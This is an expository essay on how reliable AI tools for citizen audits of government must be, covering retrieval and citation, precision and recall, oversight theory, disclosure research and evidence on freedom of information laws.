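# Reliability requirements for AI systems used by citizens to audit governments

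## What civic audit tools do, and the steps between a public record and a consequence

A civic audit tool is an AI system that people outside government use to examine laws, budgets, spending or the claims of officials. Residents, reporters and watchdog groups have long done this work by hand, and many countries have a freedom of information (FOI) law, which gives people a right to request records that public bodies hold. Public records can still go unread, because reading them takes time and expertise. A city budget can run to hundreds of pages and a national spending bill to thousands, and few people know enough accounting or law to read either one well.

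*Making Government Readable*, by the New York reform group Citizens Union, describes some everyday cases. When the city posts a 200-page PDF, the information is technically public, but most residents still have no practical way to find out what it means for them. Minutes of neighbourhood board meetings are full of acronyms. Journalists and advocacy groups explain such documents for a broad audience, but a parent looking at a school rezoning plan usually has a question about one school. People with spare time, fluent English and some experience of city hall get their answers anyway, so the gap mostly affects everyone else.

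Andrej Karpathy (2026), an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, hoped in a post on X on 4 April that society could use AI to make governments legible, as governments have historically done to society. Governments already publish an enormous amount of data, so Karpathy thinks the limit on accountability has been "intelligence", meaning the ability to process that data, combine it with expertise and draw useful conclusions. Karpathy's example is a 4,000-page omnibus bill, which is legally transparent but opaque to nearly everyone. Until now, only a few professionals, such as investigative journalists, could work through such material. Karpathy thinks AI might remove this limit, which could let more people track changes between versions of a bill, compare legislators' votes with their speeches, and trace connections from a lobbyist to a client, a committee and a vote. Karpathy suggests that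 local government may be the most interesting case because the press covers it less. The post was prompted by a small demonstration of the idea from Harry Rushworth, whom Karpathy quoted and who had just released an organisation chart of the British government, saying that none existed (reprinted in Fred Talks, 2026).

The claim about scarcity fits bills and budgets well, but it fits badly where agencies are slow or unwilling to hand over records, because the ability to read documents doesn't help until they arrive. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that the backlog of US federal FOI requests reached a record in the 2025 fiscal year, and that the Department of Education took an average of 171 days to answer a simple request. US agencies are also adopting AI tools to redact text automatically before release, according to a Washington Post investigation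 described in Yildirim (2026), *Trump Admin Is Reportedly Giving FOIA Requests an AI Makeover*. Karpathy concedes that the same tools "can easily cut the other way".

A second gap in the argument is that the post groups "visibility, legibility and accountability" together. Accountability means that officials must explain their conduct and face consequences for it. A machine that reads quickly can make a budget legible, but a treasurer can still ignore a letter asking about it.

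### Four tasks

People ask civic audit tools to do at least four different jobs, and the typical mistake differs from one to the next.

- Explaining a law: "Does the new e-bike rule apply to me if I only deliver food at weekends?" The usual danger is a missing exception or definition.
- Answering a question about a budget: "Did the city spend more on road repair last year than the year before?" Here there is normally one right number, and the tool may fetch the wrong year, or the planned figure instead of the actual one.
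- Screening payments for problems: "Which of last year's payments look like duplicates?" The output is a list, and it can be wrong in two ways at once, by including innocent payments and by leaving out bad ones.
- Checking an official claim: "The mayor says school funding has risen every year since 2022. Has it?" Much depends on what the mayor meant, and whether the figures allow for inflation.

A tool that does one of these jobs well may be poor at another. For example, a system's good summaries of bills are little evidence that it can add up invoices.

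### How a language model answers from documents

Most current tools rely on a language model, a program that produces text one small piece at a time by estimating what is likely to come next. Developers train it on a vast body of writing, then train it further to follow instructions and answer questions. This training leaves statistical patterns in the model rather than documents it can consult, and includes nothing published after the training ended. If a model without access to outside records is asked what a particular county paid for road salt, it may produce a figure of about the right size that matches no record.

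Retrieval is the standard remedy. Software searches a chosen collection of records and gives the model the relevant passages or figures, and the model writes its answer from those. Mendoza, Aronson and colleagues describe an example in *Improving LLM Access to Federal Open Data*, using a US government health dataset called PLACES. Someone asks what share of adults in Worcester County, Massachusetts, went to the dentist in 2018. The model finds a tool that can reach the dataset, works out which settings the tool needs (the year, the dental measure, the county level) and sends them to it. The tool queries the database and returns the number, which the model puts into a sentence. In this example, the model connects to the tool through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024 and most large AI firms have since adopted.

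The team, at the US General Services Administration, also measured how much the connection helped. In 2025 it asked ChatGPT and Google's Gemini questions with a single correct numerical answer. Without a data connection, the models got none of the federal spending questions right and 2.1% of the health questions. When the researchers gave models a simulated reply from the database, accuracy was close to 100%, so the models' difficulty was in finding the number rather than reading it. A purpose-built connection raised accuracy from 18% to 95%. The scores without a connection are probably out of date, because models have improved a great deal since then. The difficulty of finding the right number is likely to last longer, and so are the remaining errors. Even with the right database connected, one answer in twenty was wrong, on questions much simpler than those in most audits.

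Mendoza and colleagues also describe how a model would often link to the official PLACES website while giving a figure that it had queried incorrectly, or that did not come from PLACES at all. A user who clicked the link would find a genuine government site and trust the number, an effect the team calls a "veneer of authority". A link is therefore a weak form of sourcing. For auditing, traceability means that a reader can follow each statement to the exact passage, table cell or calculation behind it. It should be paired with abstention, where the tool replies that it cannot answer from the records it has.

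Retrieval also passes on any imbalance in the collection. *Building Political Superintelligence*, an essay in the Free Systems newsletter, echoes Karpathy's hopes and proposes that AI agents watch council and school board meetings for people. It also reports that AI models in Japan steered left-wing voters towards the Communist Party, apparently because the models could read plenty of the party's own website but very little from established newspapers or the other parties.

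### Tools in use in 2026

Groups with different politics now run such tools. The Oversight Project, a conservative watchdog in the United States, added an AI research assistant to its Doc Depot archive on 22 October 2026. Users can also connect an assistant they already have, such as Claude, ChatGPT or Grok. According to *AI助美國公民篩選政府海量文件 強化監督透明度* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the launch, the archive holds more than 4 million pages, obtained mainly through FOI requests and correspondence with Congress. One advertised use is assembling a timeline of the pardons President Biden signed by autopen. As reported there, the launch pitch focused on speed and ease of use and included no commitment on how answers would cite their sources.

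GovQuery comes from the Program Integrity Alliance, a non-partisan non-profit in Washington. It searches reports from the Government Accountability Office (the audit office of Congress), agency inspectors general and the Congressional Research Service, along with Justice Department material, Congress.gov and the Federal Register, where US agencies publish their rules. The group promises "traceable, relevant AI summaries grounded in real sources" on its *Integrity Lab* page. Anyone can test that promise by opening the links, which makes it better than a general assurance of quality.

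In Britain, the civic technology charity mySociety keeps AI further in the background. It runs TheyWorkForYou, a site where people can follow what members of Parliament say and how they vote. Staff have used language models to help build scrapers that collect details of all-party parliamentary groups, which are informal groups of members interested in a subject. They have also used the models to write rules for sorting text into categories. A person can read these rules before they run, which is harder to do with a model's judgement on each document. The charity has had a written AI framework since July 2024 and has promised to use AI only where it is the best tool for the job. It also scrutinises the government's use of AI.

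Researchers at the University of Washington built GovScape, a search system for 10 million PDFs that US government websites hosted during Donald Trump's first term. It also accepts visual queries, such as "redacted documents" or "pie charts". Users find files with it and interpret them themselves. The team processed the whole collection for under $1,500, or about a dollar for every 47,000 pages, which is some of the best support for Karpathy's argument. Individuals can manage smaller collections alone. 404 Media's *Data Hoarder Uses AI to Create Searchable Database of Epstein Files* describes how a Reddit user made more than 33,000 disordered pages from a congressional committee searchable by person, organisation, place and date.

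Many of these services are becoming technically similar. The Program Integrity Alliance also offers an MCP connection. The Free Law Project's *Using the CourtListener MCP in Claude, ChatGPT, and Other AI Assistants* describes one for millions of American court decisions, and the US Government Publishing Office's *AI Agents Meet Federal Data* announces a public preview of one for official federal documents. The same assistant can therefore search both a conservative group's archive and the government's own. But the collections differ. Doc Depot holds what one organisation chose to request and managed to get, while GovQuery relies heavily on the government's internal auditors. An assistant could easily give different answers about the same agency depending on which collection it used, even if it reported each one faithfully.

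### From record to response

A civic audit tool's output affects a government only after several other steps. The full process has six steps: record, extraction, AI output, human check, publication and response.

A town hires a firm to resurface its roads under a contract capped at $400,000. In March the council raises the cap to $430,000. By December the town has paid the firm $460,000 in five payments, $30,000 over the new cap, because a flood made extra repairs necessary and nobody asked the council to approve the additional cost.

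If every step works, the town posts the record, which consists of the contract, the amendment and the payment ledger. Software turns the scanned pages into text and figures, a step called extraction. The tool then reports that payments exceeded the amended ceiling by $30,000, with links to the clause and the five ledger rows. A resident opens the links and redoes the sum. The local newspaper gives the public works director a right of reply, meaning a chance to respond before publication, and prints the figure with the director's account of the flood. Finally, the town auditor makes the council vote in public on the extra money. The auditor is the responder, meaning the person or group that can act on a finding. In other cases the responder might be a prosecutor, a legislator, an editor or the voters.

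If the town never posted the amendment, the tool will compare $460,000 with the old ceiling and report an overrun of $60,000, twice the true size. That answer is faithful, because the documents support everything in it, but it is not factually accurate, because it is not true of the world. A model can also give an accurate answer that is unfaithful, such as when it silently corrects a misprint in a budget using something it learned in training. A reader who checks the cited page will not find the corrected version there.

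An extraction error can also hide a real overrun. If the software misreads a blurred payment of $80,000 as $50,000, the total drops to exactly $430,000 and the overrun disappears. This is arguably worse than a false accusation, because people tend to check accusations, but hardly anyone checks a report that finds no problem.

The model may also get the figures right but write that the firm "overbilled" the town. The ledger records what the town paid, not who was at fault, so the output is unfaithful even though its number is right. The human check should catch the word, but a hurried resident who only confirms that the ledger says $460,000 will miss it. If a newspaper then skips the call to the director, its story will also leave out the flood. That omission is material because it would change a reasonable reader's conclusion. People will suspect a cosy deal when the actual causes were a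 flood and sloppy paperwork.

The last step can fail even when all the others succeed. For example, a correct and fair finding changes nothing if the town has no auditor and the council ignores the story.

### Leads, findings and two kinds of error

The accuracy a tool needs depends on how people use its output. A lead is only a reason to look closer, such as "these payments appear to exceed the contract". A finding is a published claim of fact, such as "the town broke its own spending limit". Much of the harm these tools could do comes from people publishing leads as if they were findings.

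For screening, two measures make the difference concrete. Precision is the share of flagged items that are real problems. Recall is the share of real problems that the tool flags. Imagine 10,000 payments, of which 100 are duplicates, so that the base rate (the share of all items examined that are real problems) is 1%. A tool flags 200 payments, and 80 of those are true duplicates. Then

precision = 80 / 200 = 40%

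recall = 80 / 100 = 80%

This tool is very useful to a reporter looking for leads, because it cuts 10,000 payments to 200 and keeps four-fifths of the duplicates. But if someone posts the list online under the heading "duplicate payments", it will be seriously misleading, because 120 of the 200 entries are false. Setting the tool to flag fewer payments would usually raise precision and lower recall, and the right balance depends on who checks the list before anyone else sees it. The 20 duplicates the tool missed are harder to deal with, because the only way to learn that they exist is to check a sample of the unflagged payments by hand.

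## When outside scrutiny changes what officials do: the theory of oversight

Most political science research on how responders decide what to investigate is about the US Congress, which writes laws and leaves federal agencies to carry them out. Legislators know far less about the agencies' work than the agencies do, and they have little time to learn more. A town auditor with two staff and several thousand invoices to check is in much the same position.

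### Patrols and alarms

McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished two kinds of oversight. In police-patrol oversight, legislators search for violations themselves by examining a sample of what agencies do. In fire-alarm oversight, they give outsiders the means to spot violations and complain, such as access to records or a hearing before the agency, and wait for complaints. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that critics who had long accused Congress of neglecting oversight were looking only for the police-patrol kind.

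McCubbins and Schwartz thought legislators had good reasons to prefer alarms. A patrol spends most of its time on conduct that nobody objects to, and it still misses problems because it examines only a sample. An alarm comes from someone who has already done the searching with their own time and money, and it points to a particular case. Alarms also help with vague laws. If a statute requires an agency to charge reasonable fees, a legislator may not know that a fee is unreasonable until somebody complains. A legislator who deals with the complaint also gains a grateful constituent.

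Later work found more patrolling than this account suggests. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) point out that congressional committees spend considerable resources on monitoring agencies, and *Keeping tabs on the executive* (2023) reports that Congress oversees the executive branch much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought. Hall and Miler (2008) noted that researchers had learned a good deal about the procedures that give legislators control over agencies, but much less about why an individual legislator decides to step in.

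A civic audit tool can serve as either a patrol or an alarm. When it reads every payment a town made last year, it carries out a more thorough patrol than McCubbins and Schwartz had in mind, because it doesn't need to sample. When its operator writes to the auditor about the five payments to the road firm, the letter is an alarm. The main change is that outsiders now have the means to carry out patrols.

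This fills a gap in the older system, which needed somebody to be hurt and to notice it. *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021) illustrates the gap with the example of students, who complain when a teaching assistant gives them an unexpectedly low grade but not when the grade is unexpectedly high. In the same way, a firm will complain if the town forgets to pay it but has every reason to keep quiet if the town pays it twice. Software that reads the whole ledger may catch the double payment. But its operator still decides which results to pass on, so a partisan group can patrol the whole ledger and raise only the alarms that suit its side.

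### When a listener can learn from an informant

Anyone who relies on alarms has to decide whom to believe. The sociologist Max Weber argued that bureaucracies keep their knowledge secret to protect their position, and some later scholars concluded that legislators lose all control of the work they delegate. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, thought legislators' control depended on whether they could learn from other people, and built a model to find out when they can.

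In the model, an agency has proposed a new policy, and a legislator must accept it or keep the old one. She doesn't know which would suit her better. An informant knows, and tells her that the proposal is either better or worse for her than the old policy, but may be lying. With probability v, a third party called the verifier then reveals the truth. If this exposes a lie, the informant pays a penalty t. The legislator can also pay to investigate for herself before she chooses.

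A person can learn something from an informant if their interests are similar, if verification is likely, if lying carries a penalty, or if somebody involved has taken a visible action that required some sacrifice. Outside a few extreme cases, no single condition guarantees learning, but if all four are missing, the person learns nothing. Some of the conditions also depend on each other. The expected penalty for a lie is the penalty multiplied by the chance of exposure, so a penalty deters less when exposure is less likely. Suppose that a losing bidder would gain $5,000 by falsely accusing the winner, and that exposure would cost the bidder $50,000. If the chance of exposure is 5%, the lie costs $2,500 on average, which is less than the gain, so lying is worthwhile. At 20%, it costs $10,000 on average, and a bidder who compares this with the gain will not lie.

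In the article, costly action means that an agency must give up resources to propose a change, so the legislator can infer that the change is large enough to be worth them. Lupia and McCubbins extended the idea in their 1998 book *The Democratic Dilemma*, which asks how voters can learn from speakers. To learn, the listener must believe that the speaker knows the subject and has a reason to be truthful. That reason can come from shared interests, verification, penalties for lying or visible effort by the speaker.

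The knowledge requirement matters a great deal for AI because the informant in the 1994 model always knows the truth and can mislead only by lying. A language model can also mislead by mistake, for instance by taking a figure from the wrong column of a budget. Each condition therefore has to guard against mistakes as well as deceit.

A resident who wants exactly what the auditor wants will still forward an AI tool's errors in good faith if they trust it too much, so shared interests are a poor safeguard against false reports. The interests of the people who run the tool still matter, because they choose which records it reads and which results to publicise.

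Verification does much better because it works the same way whether or not an error is deliberate. If a complaint links each figure to a ledger row, the auditor can check the figures in minutes. Cameron and Gordon reach a similar conclusion about elections. Challengers have strong incentives to dig up an incumbent's failures, so their warnings could tell voters a lot, but only if voters can check them with almost no effort. Otherwise the incumbent can call the warnings fake, and many voters will disregard them. The links in a complaint therefore have to lead to the figures themselves, not just to the right website.

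Lupia and McCubbins suggest that a legislator can get informants' claims checked by encouraging rival informants to compete, since each would like to damage the other's reputation. A conservative and a progressive watchdog group that read the same town contracts could check each other in this way. The check is weaker if both groups put the same badly scanned pages through the same model, because they may then agree on the same wrong total.

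Penalties can't reach the software, but they can reach whoever signs the complaint. A newspaper, for example, could lose readers or a libel case, which gives it a reason to check the complaint first. Lupia and McCubbins note that for penalties to work, the chance of catching a liar, the chance of then punishing them, and the size of the punishment must all be above zero. For someone writing from a throwaway email address, the chance of punishment is close to zero.

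Effort is the signal that AI weakens most. A twelve-page complaint with a table of payments used to mean that somebody had spent several evenings writing it, which people seldom do over a trivial matter. A language model can now produce the same document in about a minute from a one-line request, so an auditor can infer very little from its length and polish. This is a deduction from the theory, and auditors may have other ways of judging a letter in practice. Some kinds of effort are still hard to fake, such as photographing the unfinished road, phoning the public works director, or answering questions about the figures at a council meeting.

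### The responder's threshold

Even a believable alarm has to compete with other work. Hopenhayn and Lohmann (1996), in *Fire-Alarm Signals and the Political Oversight of Regulatory Agencies*, modelled a political overseer who takes cues from the media, interest groups and constituents, and who may investigate in response. A much simpler model is enough to show how accurate the alarms need to be. Let p be the share of alarms that are true, B the value to the responder of catching a real problem, and c the cost of looking into one alarm. Looking is worthwhile when

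p × B > c, or equivalently p > c / B

Suppose that B is ten times c. For example, a check takes the auditor one day, and catching a real problem is worth ten days of work. The threshold is then 10%. If 100 alarms arrive and 40 are true, checking them all costs 100 days and brings in 400 days' worth of benefit. If only 8 are true, the same 100 days bring in 80, so the auditor does better to ignore the whole batch, including the 8 alarms that are right. A fall in p from 40% to 12% makes the work less rewarding but doesn't stop it. A further fall from 12% to 8% does. (This p is the precision of the alarms, and it depends heavily on how rare real problems are.)

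The threshold falls as checking gets faster. If each alarm came with links that cut the time needed to check it from an eight-hour day to one hour, the threshold would drop from 10% to 1.25%, and the batch with 8 true alarms would be well worth reading. This is probably the best practical argument for traceability, since a developer may find it easier to make errors quick to spot than to eliminate them.

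False alarms can do harm beyond the wasted hours, such as when an innocent contractor is investigated. If each false alarm that the auditor pursues does extra harm worth 2c, the condition becomes 10p > 1 + 2(1 − p), and the threshold rises to 25%.

So far the auditor has had time for every worthwhile check. Now suppose there is time for only 20 a month. At first 50 alarms arrive each month and 40% of them are true, so 20 checks find 8 real problems on average. Then people start using AI to write complaints, and 500 alarms arrive each month, of which 16% are true. The number of true alarms has risen from 20 to 80, and p is still above the original 10% threshold, but if the auditor picks 20 alarms at random, they will find only about 3 real problems. The auditor would need some way of ranking the alarms, perhaps by the money at stake, to benefit from the extra information.

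One careless source can also lower trust in all the others. For example, two groups might write to the same auditor, whose threshold is again 10%.

| Source | Alarms | True alarms | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful group | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| Careless group | 180 | 9 | 5% |
| Both together | 200 | 19 | 9.5% |

An auditor who can tell the groups apart will check the careful group's alarms and ignore the rest. Otherwise, the auditor has to treat all the alarms alike and, because only 9.5% of them are true, ignores them all, including the careful group's. Language models may make this more likely by making every complaint equally fluent and well formatted. Signed complaints and a public record of each group's past true and false alarms would help the auditor tell the groups apart.

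Cameron and Gordon describe a related problem in appeal courts, based on a model by Beim, Hirsch and Kastellec. A lower-court judge's dissent can alert the Supreme Court to a bad ruling, but a judge with extreme views may dissent so often that the Court stops paying attention. Lost trust may be slow to return, since an auditor who has stopped reading citizens' letters won't find out that they have improved.

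The model is least realistic about B, the value to the responder, which may differ a lot from the value to the public. A prosecutor from the mayor's party may gain so little from catching the mayor that B is smaller than c, in which case even a perfectly accurate alarm isn't worth pursuing. The same prosecutor might pursue a very weak alarm about an opponent.

### When more disclosure doesn't help

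Accurate information can also make officials behave worse. In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, Prat (2005) shows that information about a decision itself, as opposed to its consequences, can push officials to conform.

In a version of Prat's numerical example, a town treasurer must decide whether to pull the town's reserves out of the market before a possible crash. The chance of a crash is 50%. Half of all treasurers are good and half are bad, and nobody, including the treasurer, knows which kind this one is. A good treasurer always senses a coming crash but, if the market is safe, is only guessing. A bad treasurer is guessing in both cases.

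Suppose residents see every trade and expect the treasurer to act on the treasurer's own judgement. If the treasurer pulls out and the market crashes, residents put the chance that the treasurer is good at two-thirds. If the treasurer pulls out and the market holds, the chance stays at one-half. Staying in also leaves it at one-half if the market holds, but if the market crashes the chance falls to zero, because a good treasurer would have seen the crash coming. Pulling out is therefore never worse for the treasurer's reputation and sometimes better. A treasurer who wants to keep the job will always pull out, whatever they privately believe, and will be right half the time. Residents will also learn nothing about the treasurer's ability, because good and bad treasurers act alike.

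If residents see only whether the decision turned out well, the treasurer has to be right as often as possible to impress them. That means following the treasurer's own judgement, which is right five times in eight.

Prat also found that officials have less reason to conform when the public is more likely to see the consequences, because a visible failure hurts them. Many open-government laws fit this finding. Sweden, for example, releases internal recommendations only after officials have carried out the decision. *Costly transparency* (2012) similarly finds that when the public already has a strong view of the situation and gains from seeing the outcome, it does better if it doesn't also see the decision. Civic audit tools could easily put too much scrutiny on what officials do and too little on the results, because a language model can read votes, speeches and meeting transcripts the same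 day, whereas the results of a school reform may take years to appear.

The best evidence against this worry comes from two studies of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, and Prat co-wrote one of them. In 1993 the committee's members learned that transcripts of their meetings would become public. *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) used software to compare the members' language before and after. It found signs that members conformed more but also put more work into their contributions, and the second effect seemed to be stronger. *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) used records from 1970 to 2008 to estimate how often members recommended the right policy. Transparency led to worse recommendations in booms, better ones in recessions, and better ones overall.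 The biggest change was that members suppressed their policy biases to look competent and unbiased. These officials are unusually expert and have large staffs, and the public waits five years for the transcripts, so the results are better evidence for delayed disclosure than for having software watch every meeting live.

Disclosure can also fail because nobody uses it. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) examines eighteen policies that make organisations publish specific facts, such as how likely a car is to roll over. These policies worked only when people got facts they wanted, at a time and place and in a form that let them act, and routinely used those facts in their decisions. The organisations also had to factor people's reactions into their own decisions. Diners can use a hygiene grade in a restaurant window because they see it as they choose where to eat. But when the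 US government used colour-coded alerts to announce that the danger of terrorism had risen, millions of people had no idea what to do about it, and many came to ignore the alerts.

By this standard, the timing of an audit can matter as much as its accuracy. A finding about the road contract is much more useful to the council in the week before it votes on the extra money than a month later. Officials may also adapt to the audits. The Transparency Policy Project, which Fung, Graham and Weil set up, lists attempts to game the system among the obstacles to disclosure. For example, if officials know that a tool flags contracts above $50,000, they can split one contract into two.

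It's unclear how much of this applies to governments, because most of the eighteen policies concern companies. Residents can't switch town treasurers the way diners can switch restaurants. Fung and colleagues also distinguish their cases from right-to-know laws, which require general openness so that people can hold officials to account. The lesson probably applies best when the user is a responder. A state auditor choosing next year's inspections follows a routine and has a real choice to make, so a tool may achieve more by improving the list of inspections than by reaching 50,000 residents.

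This still assumes that the auditor is able and willing to act. Fox (2015), in *Social Accountability*, objects to theories that treat citizens as officials' bosses, because they assume that citizens are in charge when that is what they need to show. The objection applies to several of the models above. Fox reinterpreted the evidence on citizen monitoring of public services, drawing mainly on 25 quantitative evaluations, many of them field experiments. Programmes that gave people information in the hope that they would organise and put pressure on officials had mixed results. Programmes did much better when they combined several tactics, made it easier for people to act together, and strengthened the government's ability to respond. Fox calls citizens' collective action "voice" and the government's ability to respond "teeth". When citizen pressure changed anything, it was often by getting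 an official oversight body to act. A watchdog group in a town with no auditor might therefore do more good by campaigning for one than by improving its software.

The more ambitious programmes combine several measures, however, so a good result doesn't show which one produced it. Conditions also vary so much between countries and services that Fox doubts "does it work?" has a general answer. People can also disagree about what counts as success. In Mexico, at most a third of the regional councils set up to oversee a rural food programme acted independently. By that count the scheme mostly failed, but Fox points out that it worked for the millions of low-income people whom the independent councils represented.

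## What freedom of information laws have changed

Freedom of information laws are the largest test so far of whether opening records to outsiders changes what officials do. More than 130 countries have one, according to *Are Freedom of Information Laws Working?*, an overview from the Center for International Private Enterprise. Researchers have reached conflicting answers about whether these laws reduce corruption, largely because they measured different things.

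### How a request works

In the road contract example, a tool that never saw the amendment reported an overrun twice the true size. A resident could have asked the town for the missing page. Under the British law, she would write to the council, give her name and an address for the reply, and describe the record she wants. She wouldn't have to say why. The council would have 20 working days to answer.

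Staff first search for the record. They can refuse if the search would cost too much, and for a government department the limit is about three and a half days of one person's time. If they find the record, they check whether an exemption allows them to withhold any of it. In central government, the exemption for personal information is by far the most common. For many exemptions, staff must also weigh the public interest in releasing the record against the public interest in withholding it. They then send the record, perhaps with parts blacked out, or explain why they won't. A requester who disagrees can ask the same body for an internal review, then complain to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates the law, and finally go to a tribunal. Requests under American federal and state laws follow roughly the same steps, with different deadlines, fees and routes of appeal.

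The wording of a request matters a lot. A clerk can find "any amendment to this year's resurfacing contract" in minutes, but "all documents and communications concerning road maintenance" could easily exceed the cost limit. mySociety's *New ICO guidance* (2026) points out that the 20 days start again if the council has to ask what the resident means.

### Why the effect on corruption is hard to measure

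A country may pass an FOI law because of a scandal or because reformers have just won an election. A comparison of corruption before and after the law will then include the effects of the scandal or the new government as well as those of the law.

There is also a problem with counting corruption at all. Suppose that officials in one state commit 100 corrupt acts a year and prosecutors win a conviction for 10% of them, which makes 10 convictions. A strong new FOI law doubles the chance of getting caught, so convictions rise to 20. Officials notice this and commit a fifth fewer corrupt acts. Now

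80 acts × 20% = 16 convictions

Corruption is 20% lower than before the law, but convictions are 60% higher. Anyone who compared only convictions would wrongly conclude that the law had made officials more corrupt.

These made-up figures follow the pattern that Cordis and Warren found in the United States. *Sunshine as disinfectant* (2014) tracked corruption convictions of state and local officials in states that switched from a weak FOI law to a strong one. Convictions roughly doubled soon after the switch and then declined. From the decline, Cordis and Warren estimated that officials were committing about 20% fewer corrupt acts. The changes were larger in states with more intense media coverage (also reported in CT by the Numbers, *Strong Freedom-of-Information Laws Reduce Government Corruption About 20 Percent, Study Finds*, 2014). The state laws don't cover federal officials, whose convictions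 in the same states showed no matching change, which makes it less likely that prosecutors had simply become tougher on everyone.

The evidence for the doubling of conviction rates is stronger than the evidence for the 20% fall in corruption. Nobody can count undetected bribes, so Cordis and Warren inferred the fall in corruption from the later fall in convictions. But a strong law might also expose a backlog of old cases, and convictions would then drop once prosecutors had cleared it, even if officials behaved exactly as before. The deterrent effect is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

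### Why studies across countries look worse

International comparisons are much less encouraging. *Do Freedom of Information Laws Decrease Corruption?* (Costa, 2013) treated the recent adoption of FOI laws in several countries as a natural experiment. In the countries that adopted a law, perceived corruption rose and the measured quality of governance fell. An earlier version with the same title (Tavares, 2007) found a possible decrease in corruption in countries with plurality elections, where the candidate with the most votes wins the seat. *Freedom of Information Acts and Public Sector Corruption* (Escaleras, Lin and Register, 2010) found no clear benefit in developed countries, and found that FOI laws were associated with more corruption in developing countries with weak institutions.

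These studies mostly use indices of perceived corruption, which draw on the opinions of people such as business executives and country experts. If newspapers use a new law to expose corrupt contracts, those people will probably rate the country as more corrupt, even if officials have started to behave better. The decline in governance quality that Costa found is a little harder to explain in this way, although governance ratings also depend heavily on opinion.

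Vadlamannati and Cooray (2017), in *Transparency pays?*, give the best support for this explanation. They used data on 132 countries from 1990 to 2011 and tried to correct for countries choosing whether to adopt a law. Adoption was associated with a rise in perceived corruption, which they attribute to better detection. The rise appeared in countries that also had a freer press, active non-governmental organisations (NGOs) and more political competition, where one would expect people to use the records. Perceived corruption then tended to decline as the law aged. A study that follows countries for only a few years after adoption could therefore show only the rise.

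The strength of the law matters too. Cordis and Warren compared strong laws with weak ones. A study that records only whether a country has a law will treat one that agencies ignore the same as one that works. *Are governments with stronger FOI laws also more corrupt?* (Student Press Law Center, 2013) describes a comparison of 168 countries by Edson Tandoc, then a doctoral student at the University of Missouri. Countries with long-established laws had less corruption, but countries with more rigorous enforcement had more. These are correlations, and the causation could easily run the other way. A government with a serious corruption problem has more reason to write a tough law, and many of the oldest laws belong to rich democracies that had fairly honest governments anyway.

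A strong freedom of information law probably helps people catch corrupt officials where there is a press to use it and a prosecutor to act on the results. It is less certain that the law then deters corruption, and there is little reason to expect much from a law that is not put into practice. A civic audit tool that works would probably also expose more corruption, so the first town to adopt one might look more corrupt than its neighbors for several years.

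### What requests achieve in experiments

Experiments avoid the problem of timing because researchers randomly choose who makes a request. *Is Transparency an Effective Anti-Corruption Strategy?* (Peisakhin and Pinto, 2010) describes an experiment with slum residents in Delhi who were applying for ration cards, which entitle poor households to subsidised food. Some residents applied and waited. Others added a letter of support from an NGO, paid a bribe, or followed up with a request under India's Right to Information Act asking what had happened to their application.

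In a small experiment covering one service in one city, a bribe got the fastest results, and an information request was almost as effective. Most people in the NGO letter group waited about as long as those who had done nothing extra. The result is striking because the information request was legal and cost very little.

It is less clear that the residents benefited from the information itself, because they wanted ration cards. India's law allows an information commission to fine an official personally for failing to answer on time without good reason, so a request gave a particular official a reason to deal with a particular application. This fine is the penalty in the oversight theory above. Language models could help someone write such a request, but they couldn't replace the fine as a reason for officials to act.

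For *Transparency at the Parish Pump*, Worthy, John and Vannoni (2017) asked parish councils, the smallest unit of English local government, for the same information, randomly choosing whether to send each a formal FOI request or an informal one. Councils were roughly twice as likely to comply with formal requests. This is good evidence that a legal right helps people get records from small public bodies, but it can't show whether those councils governed any better afterwards.

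In *Does FOI Work?*, Hazell, Worthy and Glover (2010) used interviews, press coverage and a survey of requesters to assess whether FOI in British central government had met six aims set by its supporters. They found that it had made government more transparent and, with help from the press and others who used the records, more accountable. But it hadn't improved the quality of decisions, the public's understanding of them, participation in politics or trust in government. The failure on trust isn't very surprising, because most people encounter FOI through news stories, and good record-keeping is unlikely to make the news.

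### Who asks, and who reads the answers

British councils have received 60–70% of all freedom of information (FOI) requests since the law took effect in 2005, according to Worthy. They get about 467,000 a year, ten times as many as central government (Sharman, 2019, *Councils handling nearly half a million FOI requests every year*). This existing demand fits Karpathy's idea that AI may help most in local government.

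Many requesters aren't auditing anyone, though. In early 2026 the National Archives received more than a quarter of all requests to the British central government bodies that publish request figures, and the growth in its requests came from people seeking veterans' service records. In the United States, companies collect records in bulk to find out which public bodies might buy their clients' products. Two of them, SmartProcure and Pursuit, each send around 180,000 requests a year, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Is Flooding Public Records Offices With Requests* (2026), and a third, NationGraph, claims to send about 10,000 a day. The town clerk of Panton, Vermont, who also handles the budget and tax disputes for its 660 residents, used to hear from SmartProcure about once a year. Now the company writes every quarter, and other firms write at least monthly.

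Far more people read the answers to FOI requests than make the requests. In mySociety's *What next for FOI?* (2026), the charity's chief executive, Louise Crow, says that people view each request on WhatDoTheyKnow, its British site for publishing requests and replies, 160 times or more. Crow adds that many of these readers may not know the information came from an FOI request. One well-chosen request can therefore be worth more to the public than hundreds of private ones, if somebody publishes the reply.

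Newspapers have traditionally done much of the work of requesting government records, publishing them and, when necessary, suing for them. *Dark deserts* (Posner-Ferdman and Cuillier, 2025) found that US states with fewer newspapers relative to their size comply worse with their own public records laws, as do states where press associations are short of money. Other differences between states might explain some of this. But a clerk who ignores requests is more likely to worry about a lawsuit from a newspaper than from a resident with a chatbot. If newspapers do improve compliance, software that reads documents will replace only part of what a town loses when its paper closes.

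### Getting the records or understanding them

Karpathy's argument applies only once people have the records, and British figures show how often a request fails before that stage. Cabinet Office's *Freedom of Information statistics* (2026) give these outcomes for the 20,592 requests that 39 central government bodies received from January to March:

| Outcome | Requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Granted in full | 5,380 | 26% |
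| Withheld, wholly or partly, under an exemption | 5,253 | 26% |
| Information not held | 3,932 | 19% |
| Refused as too costly | 2,196 | 11% |
| Too unclear to answer | 2,010 | 10% |
| Not yet processed or on hold | 1,613 | 8% |
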